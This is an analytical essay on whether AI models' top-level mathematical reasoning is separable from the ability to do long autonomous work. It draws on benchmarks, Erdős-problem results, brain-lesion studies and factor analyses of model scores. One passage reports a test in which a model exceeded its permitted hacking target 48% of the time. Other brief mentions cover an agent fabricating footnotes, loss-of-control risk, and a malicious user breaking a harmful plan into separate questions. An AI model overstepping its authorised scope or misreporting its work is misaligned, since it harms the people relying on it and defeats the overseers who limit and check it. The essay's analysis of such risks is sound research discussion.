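# Can an AI Model Reason Like a Genius and Still Be Unable to Hold a Job?

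## The two capabilities and the question about them

AI models in late 2026 solve nearly every problem on one of the hardest tests of mathematical reasoning, and they have settled a few questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. Yet when Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, asked in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research and development, its answer began "Not yet". A person who can refute an eighty-year-old conjecture could presumably learn an office job in a month or two, and if she couldn't, her employer would look for a special explanation. The question is whether AI models' difficulty with jobs also needs a special explanation, or whether solving hard problems and holding a job are different abilities for them.

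Genius-level reasoning is the ability to solve self-contained intellectual problems as well as the best human specialists, across many fields. A problem is self-contained if its statement includes everything a solver needs to recognise a right answer, such as a conjecture to prove or a diagnosis to reach from a complete file. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal without outside direction through many dependent steps over days or weeks, noticing and fixing mistakes along the way. A drop-in employee is an AI system that can take over a remote worker's whole job with no more guidance than a new hire gets. Such a system would need long-horizon agency, and it would also have to learn a particular firm's habits and guess what a vague request is for. It would not need genius-level reasoning, since most people who hold jobs are not the best specialists in anything.

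The line between reasoning and agency is less clear than these definitions suggest. A long proof is also a chain of dependent steps, and a prover who cannot find her own mistakes will not finish one. But the problem stays the same while she works on it, a wrong turn wastes only time, and any competent reader can check the finished argument line by line. An employee may be unable to undo a mistake, such as an email that a client has already read. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *thezvi* reports a borderline case in which a team of 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote out the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in computer-checkable form in 30 hours. That took sustained and coordinated work, but a proof checker could accept or reject every piece of it.

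### Where the ideas come from

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolates three trends. Two are growth in computing power and growth in algorithmic efficiency. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the abstract of a talk he gave that September, puts each at about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold annual gain. The third is what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes such as tools, a longer memory, or time to think before answering, which let a model use ability it already has. Aschenbrenner thought there was plenty of "obvious low-hanging fruit" of this kind, which would turn chatbots into agents and eventually into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements".

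The word "unhobbling" implies a theory about the two capabilities. A hobbled horse can already run once its straps are removed. If models are like the horse, reasoning is the hard part, and agency is easy to add once engineers remove the constraints. Two years later, chatbots have become agents, but it is much less clear whether the remaining improvements were as easy as Aschenbrenner supposed.

The other well-known image is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Each of these geniuses outdoes Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and can also work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a clever employee would. Amodei's definition therefore combines genius-level reasoning with long-horizon agency, but a reader who remembers only the slogan may not notice that it covers two capabilities.

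Economists have since separated the capabilities in this package, perhaps without meaning to. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) borrow Amodei's phrase and model an economy in which such geniuses become plentiful. Questions are points on a line from 0 to 1, and everyone knows the answer at one point, x₀ = ½. A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer. Her work on a question x is worth 1 − |x − x₀|/q, which falls to zero at distance q, and she declines to answer questions beyond that. A genius can work out the exact answer to any question, but at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. His work is worth 1 − η(x − x₀)², where η measures how hard new knowledge is to create. A manager who knows where each question lies assigns it to one type of worker or the other. While geniuses are scarce, she gives them the questions on which their advantage over routine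 workers is largest. If η is not too high, those questions lie at distance q, where routine workers stop answering. When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to questions further from anything known, and in the long run routine workers may be displaced entirely.

Agrawal and colleagues describe their AI as autonomous, but it is autonomous only in answering questions, which it never chooses. None of its answers depends on an earlier one, and because its answers are exact, it has no mistakes to notice. They call the knowledge it creates "ephemeral". The manager handles everything that would make the work a job. This is a coherent picture of genius-level reasoning without long-horizon agency, and such a system is very valuable in the model.

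### Three things "separable" can mean

Arguments about whether reasoning and agency are separable often mix three claims of different strength. The conceptual claim is that the two terms refer to different abilities, and that a system can be described as having one but not the other without contradiction. The economy described in *Genius on Demand* is enough to establish this. A stronger, statistical claim is that the two abilities vary independently across today's systems, so knowing how well a model reasons tells you little about how long it can work alone. Only data on many models can settle this. The engineering claim is that a developer could deliberately build a system with a high level of one ability and a low level of the other.

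Height and weight are different traits that tend to rise together across the population, yet some tall people are thin. Reasoning and the ability to do a job could be related in the same way in AI models. Developers train the same model for mathematics and office work because customers pay for both. That choice would make scores on the two rise together even if a developer could easily build a model that was good only at reasoning.

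Conversely, reasoning and agency might vary independently among weak models but be closely linked among the strongest, because problems at the limit of a field take weeks of trying, failing and going back, and a system that can do this in mathematics may be close to doing it in other fields. So the correlation among today's models, whether strong or weak, would not settle the engineering claim. How long a gap lasts also matters. A gap that a developer could maintain for ten years and one that closes by itself in ten months both count as separability, but they are very different for most practical purposes.

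### Ability, disposition and permission

"Agency" is also ambiguous. It can mean the ability to carry a long task through, the disposition to pursue goals and keep pursuing them without being asked, or access to the tools, accounts and permissions through which a system acts. A skilled contractor who does exactly what is on the work order has the ability but little of the disposition, while an eager intern who is still waiting for a password has the disposition but no access.

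Ability, disposition and permission all show up in the results that OpenAI published for its newest flagship model in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model turned known software flaws into working attacks on 42.4% of the tasks in a test called ExploitGym, against 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would stray beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. So ability rose while the disposition to overstep fell, at least in this test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself. Permission is separate from both. The version of Astra on sale refuses to write demonstration attacks, but testers who ran the model without its safeguards found it quite capable of writing them.

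The term long-horizon agency refers only to the ability to work alone for a long time, not to the tendency to start work unprompted. A system that could work alone for a month has this ability even if it waits for instructions. Repeatedly trying to start projects doesn't count as long-horizon agency if the system soon fails at them.

Some of the ability comes from the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, and it retains nothing between calls except what is put into its input. The scaffold passes the model's output to tools such as a browser or a command line, feeds back the results, calls the model again, keeps notes, and sometimes runs many copies at once. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a fairly simple scaffold. Anthropic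 staff gave a geometry problem that an OpenAI model had recently settled to several isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and each copy worked out its own approaches. One copy then summarised these approaches and passed them to further copies, which continued independently.

Scaffolds make a large difference to a model's performance. Mowshowitz reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Fable 5.2 scored 79% in a standard harness and 97.7% in one from the model's provider. A statement that a model can or cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold. This matters for the engineering claim because a developer may release a reasoner without a scaffold, only for customers to build one the same week.

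### How near models are to genius-level reasoning

The usual benchmark in mathematics is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with checkable answers. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version of the set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI now reports 97.6% for Astra, which leaves almost no room for the test to measure further improvement.

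Genius-level reasoning requires many fields, and mathematics is the only one in which models have exhausted the standard tests. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists in many subjects wrote to be as hard as they could make it, the best score is 65%, for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools. Astra scores 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, both life-science tests. The 37% is hard to interpret without knowing how the best geneticists would do on the same questions. Progress is quick in these fields too, since Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 at 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the computer, against 68.1% for Astra.

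Even in mathematics, the 97.6% score on Tier 4 covers only problems whose answers their authors already knew. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a harder test that uses unsolved problems. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of questions, and many are still open. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open ones on a public list for their interest and difficulty. To score, a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The systems worked without human help, in a fixed scaffold, with a budget of $300 per problem. Of the five systems tested, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

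No person had solved any of the 68 problems, so the human score to compare with 3% is in one sense zero by construction. Solving two open problems, at $300 each, would also make a good year for most mathematicians. But the result shows that a system scoring near 100% on Tier 4 can't solve every mathematics problem it is given. It also provides a success rate, which the famous announcements do not. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also complained that companies rarely disclose what a result cost, that outsiders don't know how far mathematicians guided the model, and that some of the solution may already have been in the literature.

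The evidence behind the announcements varies widely. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that another AI tool, Aristotle, repaired some minor errors and translated the proof into Lean, so a machine has checked it. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reportedly solved problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* appeared while formal verification was still under way, but Tao had already said that the work revealed a previously undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes.

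Outside mathematicians have looked most closely at the unit-distance problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and says it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. OpenAI consulted Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to verify the proof. People then rewrote it to make it readable, and within weeks others had substantially improved the result.

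Adamczewski and Bloom record that on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented an explicit three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten further results, three of them answers to Erdős problems. Two results on the gaps between prime numbers accompanied the September launch. One concerns how close together primes keep occurring, however far one counts. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped lower it to 186. The company has published the proofs. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

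A proof in Lean requires almost no trust in whoever produced it. The same is true of an explicit counterexample, which anyone can test by calculation. A written proof has to be checked by referees, and until they finish, readers have to trust the company's statement that its model solved the problem. Even without the results that still depend on that trust, a good deal of evidence remains. In mathematics, at least, models can now produce some results that the best specialists had looked for and not found. They do so unreliably, and nobody outside the companies knows how many failed attempts there were for each success.

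### Recall, patience and the choice of problem

Sceptics reply that such results reward the wrong things, and one complaint is that models recombine what they have read. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, prints comments by the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, who cites Bloom's review of the unit-distance output. Most mathematicians had shared Erdős's belief that the conjecture was true and had tried to prove it. The model tried to refute it, and Bloom credits its success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a command of a vast range of known techniques. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* adds that the announcement came with no controls. A mathematician soon reproduced the result with GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, so the advance may have come more from how long somebody searched, or how they asked, than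 from a more capable model.

The objection about recall is not very strong, because a model cannot copy out a proof that nobody has written. It can reuse familiar techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and Adamczewski and Bloom allow that recombining known results can amount to legitimate research. The point about controls is a good one, but it weakens claims of rapid progress between one model and the next, not claims about the level that models have reached.

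The objection about the choice of problem is more serious. Erdős had already stated the unit-distance question exactly, and anyone who saw a valid counterexample would know that it settled the matter. Somebody else had done the manager's work of defining the task and what would count as success. Early in 2026, Tao noticed that solutions tended to be simpler the more they owed to AI, and that on harder problems people still planned the strategy while the model filled in pieces. Later results have weakened that observation but not overturned it. Bloom's remark about patience also suggests that a solver who can try every path has little need to judge which ones are worth trying. Patience can replace that judgement in a proof search, but not in an office, where each attempt uses up a colleague's afternoon or a client's goodwill.

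Tests of professional work have the same limitation, though their designers meant them to be realistic. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them and found the tasks so well-defined and self-contained that a high score would not imply the automation of any profession. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* had reported the same pattern in results from 2025. Models did well when they had the brief, the data and all the requirements, and less well where a worker has to build up connections over time or infer what a client hasn't said outright. Scores are far lower on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched the paid professional on 15.8% of them, and Mowshowitz notes a large further gain for Fable 5.2.

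The objection shows how much of an ordinary job consists of something other than solving problems that somebody has already posed. Genius-level reasoning by definition means solving such problems, so none of this shows that models reason less well than their mathematics scores suggest.

### Why the answer bears on risk

Many people take comfort from how badly models do as employees. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher describes an agent that made up the footnotes while moving his article from one website to another. It is hard to picture such a system helping to kill thousands of people or escaping human control.

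The comfort depends on the assumption that doing great harm takes the same abilities as holding a job. If some kind of serious harm requires only reasoning from the model, and reasoning can advance far ahead of agency, then a model might be dangerous for years while still failing as an employee. A malicious person could play the manager's role in the economy of Agrawal and colleagues by breaking his plan into questions, asking the model one at a time, and carrying out the steps himself. Because he would supply the agency, the model's failings as an employee would hardly hinder him.

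Now suppose the harm requires the model itself to work unsupervised for weeks and recover from setbacks. This is a natural assumption about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Poor performance as an employee would then be real evidence of safety, but only if the model failed because it lacked long-horizon agency. A model that fails at a firm because it does not know the firm's unwritten habits may have all the persistence it needs for other purposes. And if agency tends to catch up with reasoning within a year or two, a poor work record today is some evidence about how much time is left, but very little about whether the next system will be safe.

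## Whether the two abilities rise together, in people and in models

People who reason well tend to do well at work, though the link looks weaker now than it did to psychologists in the 1990s. Some brain injuries almost eliminate this link. The patients resemble, at least superficially, a model that can refute a conjecture but can't hold a job.

### Clever patients with chaotic lives

Neurologists know one of these patients as EVR. He was 35 when surgeons removed a brain tumour and damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Eslinger and Damasio described the case in 1985, and *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) retells it. EVR had been prudent and responsible, but after the operation he lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised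 business, divorced, and finally had to move in with his parents. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* adds that he had been a successful accountant, and that after the operation he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. Yet he scored normally or better on virtually every conventional test of language, intelligence and attention.

An examiner who asks one question at a time organises the task for the patient. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* notes that conventional tests rarely require anyone to plan for more than a few minutes. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) used two tests that left the organising to the patients. In the Six Elements test, patients had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks, with rules about order and timing. In the Multiple Errands test, they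 took a list to a street of shops and had to buy things such as a brown loaf, again under rules. Three patients with head injuries did very badly on both tests, typically because they spent too long on one task, although all three scored well on perception, language and intelligence. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation, and argued that the patients could not revive an earlier intention when nothing in front of them prompted it.

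*Binet's Error* describes the psychologist John Duncan's point that intelligence tests mix acquired knowledge with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An injury could therefore reduce fluid intelligence while the total score still looked normal, so the patients may have been less intelligent than their scores suggested. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, measured fluid intelligence separately in 32 patients and 30 uninjured people. They also gave lifelike tests, including a mock job interview at a hotel with nine minutes to divide evenly among three sorting tasks. Loss of fluid intelligence did not explain the patients' poor results. Patients who did badly on one lifelike test did not reliably do badly on the others, and no single brain network accounted for the failures. Smith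 and colleagues suspect that no single organising faculty exists, and that patients fail complex tasks because those tasks have more parts that can go wrong.

### Intelligence and job performance

Among people without such injuries, the classic estimate comes from Schmidt and Hunter, who in 1998 put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put it at 0.31 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The difference comes mostly from how the estimates correct for hiring. Employers turn away weak applicants, which narrows the range of scores among the people they hire and makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Earlier reviewers measured this effect in studies that followed applicants, then applied the same large correction to studies of existing staff, which made up about 80% of the total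 and in which the narrowing is usually slight. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.22. Not every personnel psychologist accepts the lower figures. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in job performance that ability accounts for, which is about a quarter at 0.51 and a twentieth at 0.22.

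EVR's history shows that high test intelligence can survive the loss of whatever keeps a working life in order. It doesn't show that anyone could develop that intelligence without the other ability, since he grew up with both and trained as an accountant before his injury. The job studies cover only people who hold jobs, so everyone in them already has enough agency to turn up and finish things, which a machine may lack. The human evidence makes a brilliant but unemployable machine more plausible, but we would need data on machines to estimate how likely one is.

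### What a single number captures

If reasoning and agency varied independently across AI models, a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark would be a poor predictor of its rank on an office-work benchmark.

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts results on a coding test nearly as well as on another mathematics test. But Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for agentic work, so 0.68 is not the correlation between reasoning and agency.

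Principal component analysis examines all the benchmarks together. An analyst multiplies each benchmark score by a weight and adds up the results, choosing the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible. That total is the first component. The second is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and later components are found the same way. The first component captures nearly all the variation if the tests all measure one thing, but little more than the other components if each test measures something different.

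Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the rest, which is what researchers mean by a general capability factor.

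One number captures half the variance, which is a great deal, and most of the other half looks like noise. When Epoch compared the remaining components with those from random data of the same shape, only the second was even borderline statistically significant. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tests, including 0.42 for The Agent Company, a simulated workplace, and 0.35 for OSWorld, which tests the operation of a desktop computer. Its negative weights are on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis, showed the list to a colleague, who immediately recognised it as a description of Claude. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, with GPT-5 last.

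The second component describes how models differ after the first has accounted for their general level. Among models that were about equally capable overall, some were relatively better at computer tasks and others at hard mathematics. The negative weight reflects this contrast and does not mean that skill in mathematics harms agency. The statistical claim predicts such a separation, but the one found here is small and barely distinguishable from chance.

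Claude's profile also changed in about a year, though it had looked like part of the model's character. The Claude models at the top of the list date from 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. By June 2026, as the first section described, Claude Fable 5 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic may have set out to change the profile, or Claude's mathematical ability may have improved along with its other abilities.

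### The trouble with comparing old models and new

In a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, those with bigger feet read better only because they tend to be older. Comparing AI models from different years can mislead in the same way. A model from 2019 fails at almost everything and a recent one does well at almost everything, so any two tests given to both old and recent models will rank them similarly.

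Epoch AI acknowledges this. Its example is time horizons, the organisation METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a window narrow enough that benchmarks can rank them differently. Comparing models of the same age would be better, but there are never many of those.

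Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares models from different periods on four older benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explains 92% of the variance. It explains 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four released after that, once developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. A second factor appears in the last group, and Krakauer interprets it as a contrast between deep search and broad recall.

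In tests on people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. Krakauer himself says that four models are far too few to establish two factors. By late 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests. When every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly luck, which would also weaken a common factor. None of the four benchmarks involves long tasks. His result is still a reason not to treat the general factor as fixed, since it may depend on what developers were doing at the time.

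Model size causes a similar problem to age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the methods psychologists use on people to a large set of results from a public leaderboard of language models. It found one dominant factor, which seemed largely to reflect how big each model was. When Kearns explicitly included size in the calculation, the dominant factor disappeared and more specific abilities emerged. Psychologists never had to make this adjustment because the number of neurons does not vary tenfold between people.

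Size is a cause of ability, and making a model bigger may well improve its reasoning and its agency together. But a correlation produced this way is weak evidence that one ability depends on the other. Larger houses tend to have more bedrooms and bigger kitchens, but a builder can still put a tiny kitchen in a large house.

### Four skills instead of one

Most models have taken only a few of the available tests, and the tests differ in difficulty. Item response theory, which examiners developed for people who sit different papers, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test at once. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's single score for each model:

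score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The discrimination, α, measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The sigmoid, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

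This formula gives each model only one C, so it cannot represent a model that reasons brilliantly but is hopeless at long tasks. Such a model would get a middling value. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own domain.

An analysis from September 2026 replaces the single capability with four skills. It also treats groups of people as test-takers alongside the models, from average members of the public up to committees of specialists. The reason for more than one skill is easy to see once people are in the table. Most people find the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests easy and score near chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite, and no single ranking can be right for both. The formula for the expected score is

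score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here c is the score a test-taker would get by guessing, which is 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. The four θs are the test-taker's skills, and the four a's are positive weights for how much each skill counts on that benchmark. The difficulty, d, is the level the weighted skills must reach for a score halfway between guessing and full marks.

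The analysts named each skill after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract puzzles. "Scientific knowledge and reasoning" covers chemistry, biology and graduate science questions, together with FrontierMath. "Agentic capabilities" covers benchmarks made up of long tasks, including SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and the Remote Labor Index, the set of complete freelance projects. The fourth, "legacy QA", consists mostly of old question-and-answer tests that nobody runs on new models any more. The analysis therefore separates scientific reasoning from agentic capability, which gives some support to the statistical claim. It also splits reasoning into two skills, solving unfamiliar puzzles and answering scientific questions.

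Because the formula adds the weighted skills, a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of another. Statisticians call such a formula compensatory. Suppose a benchmark has no guessing, a difficulty of 4, and a weight of 1 on both science and agency. A specialist with a science skill of 4 and an agentic skill of 0 has a total of 4 and scores 50%, and so does an all-rounder with 2 of each.

Letting strength in one skill make up for weakness in another makes sense for an exam, but it is doubtful for a job, where brilliance doesn't make up for never sending the report. The alternative is to give each skill its own S-curve and multiply the results. If each skill has a threshold of 2, the specialist gets 88% on one curve and 12% on the other, or about 10% overall, while the all-rounder gets 50% on each and 25% overall. The analysts tried a multiplied version, but the calculation never converged.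 A compromise between the two formulas worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. They kept the sum for these practical reasons, and its success is not evidence that brilliance can replace persistence at work. Even in the sum, one skill can make up for another only on benchmarks that give the stronger skill some weight.

On the science skill, the best models are above every human group, with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95. The analysts put this down more to breadth of recall than to the ability to do science. Every model since 2023 is above the human groups on this skill, including models nobody would call geniuses. On the chemistry questions, specialists with doctorates in the field score 43% and the best model scores 81%. On the agentic skill, by contrast, the best models were only reaching the level of a "skilled generalist" at the end of August 2026. On the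 puzzle skill, they were about level with that group and still below the experts. These estimates predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

When the analysts left out some of the table's scores and predicted them from the rest, using four skills worked far better than using a single index. But the comparison included the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy, so some of the improvement must come from the difference between people and machines. It is unclear how much would remain if the table contained only machines.

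The data are also thin, with scores in only 6% of the table's cells and an average of about six per test-taker. Very different combinations of skills and weights therefore explain the same scores, and repeated runs of the calculation gave two different sets of skills. The analysts got a single set only after adding two assumptions. They required that a group of experts be at least as good as a less expert group at everything, and they made the calculation favor results in which each new release in a family of models was better than the one before. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the second builds in some of the improvement over time that makes abilities rise together, so the analysis is not an independent test of whether they do.

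Even then, the runs produced two different results for people, which fit the scores equally well. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic skill than the other six did, by 2.71 units on average. For scale, the analysts counted a model as well measured if the uncertainty in its skill was below 0.33. In those four runs, models are about to pass every human group at agentic work. In the other six, models pass committees of experts around the middle of 2027.

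The cause is a shortage of human results. Only one human score in the analysts' list, the one for OSWorld, clearly involves agentic work, and that 72% came from people who didn't know the software. The list has no human scores for the benchmarks that define the agentic skill. The finding that long tasks and science questions draw on different skills is therefore better supported than any claim about how close models are to people on long tasks.

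Two distinct skills can still improve together. The best models have been getting better at scientific questions, puzzles and long tasks.

### Why scores rise together

Burnham offers two explanations for the common factor. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and improving each takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities, so developers work on all of them.

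AI has sometimes looked like a set of separate abilities and sometimes like a single one. AlphaGo played go better than any person and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models that had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another. Burnham takes Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if improvement carried over freely. But he admits that they could be buying this data and still getting wide carry-over.

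Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a comparison that fits the contingent world. In November 2025 he asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second to have the better career. He said that today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. The first student's results reflect his practice, so they are weaker evidence than the second's of an ability that would carry over to other work.

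The comparison explains well how a model could excel on tests and then disappoint an employer. It is less convincing about the strongest mathematical results, since practice on old contest problems can't supply the answer to a question that had been open for eighty years. But a student who has learned every technique may still find a new use for one, and Bloom's account of the unit-distance proof, which emphasizes patience and known methods, fits Sutskever's first student quite closely.

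The truth may also lie between Burnham's two worlds. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people for over a century, and Krakauer lists several of their theories in which test scores correlate without a single cause. In one, each test draws on a sample of many small processes, and any two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If the same were true of AI, proving a theorem and running a project would share some processes, such as checking one's own work, but not others. Getting better at proofs would then improve project work somewhat, until the project depended on something that proofs never exercise.

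We can't tell these explanations apart from the correlations alone. Suppose developers have training budgets of different sizes, and each spends a share w of its budget b on mathematics and the rest on office work. If the link between the two abilities is purely contingent, reasoning ability is w × b and agency is (1 − w) × b. When every developer splits its budget equally, the two abilities are equal in every model and the correlation is 1, yet any developer could set w to 0.9 and build a model with nine times as much reasoning as agency. If the link is purely deep, both abilities equal b however the budget is split, so the correlation is also 1, but nobody could build such a model.

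A low correlation wouldn't settle the question either, because it might hold only among weak models. Developers have also tried to make nearly all the leading models in these tables good at everything, so the tables contain almost no systems deliberately made brilliant at reasoning and poor at working alone. To find out whether such a system is possible, a developer would have to train a model on much more mathematics and no office work, then see whether it got better at office work anyway.

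## How errors add up over long tasks

One argument that agency follows from reasoning relies on multiplying the chances of success at each step of a task, without comparing models. A model that reasons better gets each step right more often, and a small improvement per step lets it finish a much longer task. If the argument holds, a developer who only wants a model that is better at math will also get one that can work longer without help.

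### A small gain per step

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, a single wrong step ruins the task, and the model never repairs anything. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. For a model with 99.9% accuracy, the figure is about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show hardly any difference between the two models, but on a job of 200 steps the first would finish about 13% of the time and the second about 82%.

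Both pessimists and optimists have used this formula. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same arithmetic to make an optimistic case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% looks like a poor return on a year's work, but it doubles the length of task a model can finish, as does raising it from 99.9% to 99.95%. The arithmetic doesn't show that each halving of the error rate is as easy as the last, and the errors that remain at 99.9% may be the hardest to fix.

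Allowing the model to repair its mistakes makes a large difference. If a model with 99% accuracy notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Catching and fixing a mistake therefore helps as much as avoiding it. Whether a model can catch its mistakes depends partly on its reasoning and partly on the work. A programmer sees at once that a program has crashed, but an employee may never learn that his email offended a client.

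The formula also assumes that the model has a good chance at every step. If one step needs something the model can't do at all, the product is zero, and greater accuracy on the other steps doesn't help.

### Adding up numbers for a very long time

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure slips alone, so they removed almost every other source of error. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan, because the researchers chose the words, and it needed no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stayed in its input.

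All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without working anything out first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept it above 50% for about 69 turns, but its accuracy fell as the task went on.
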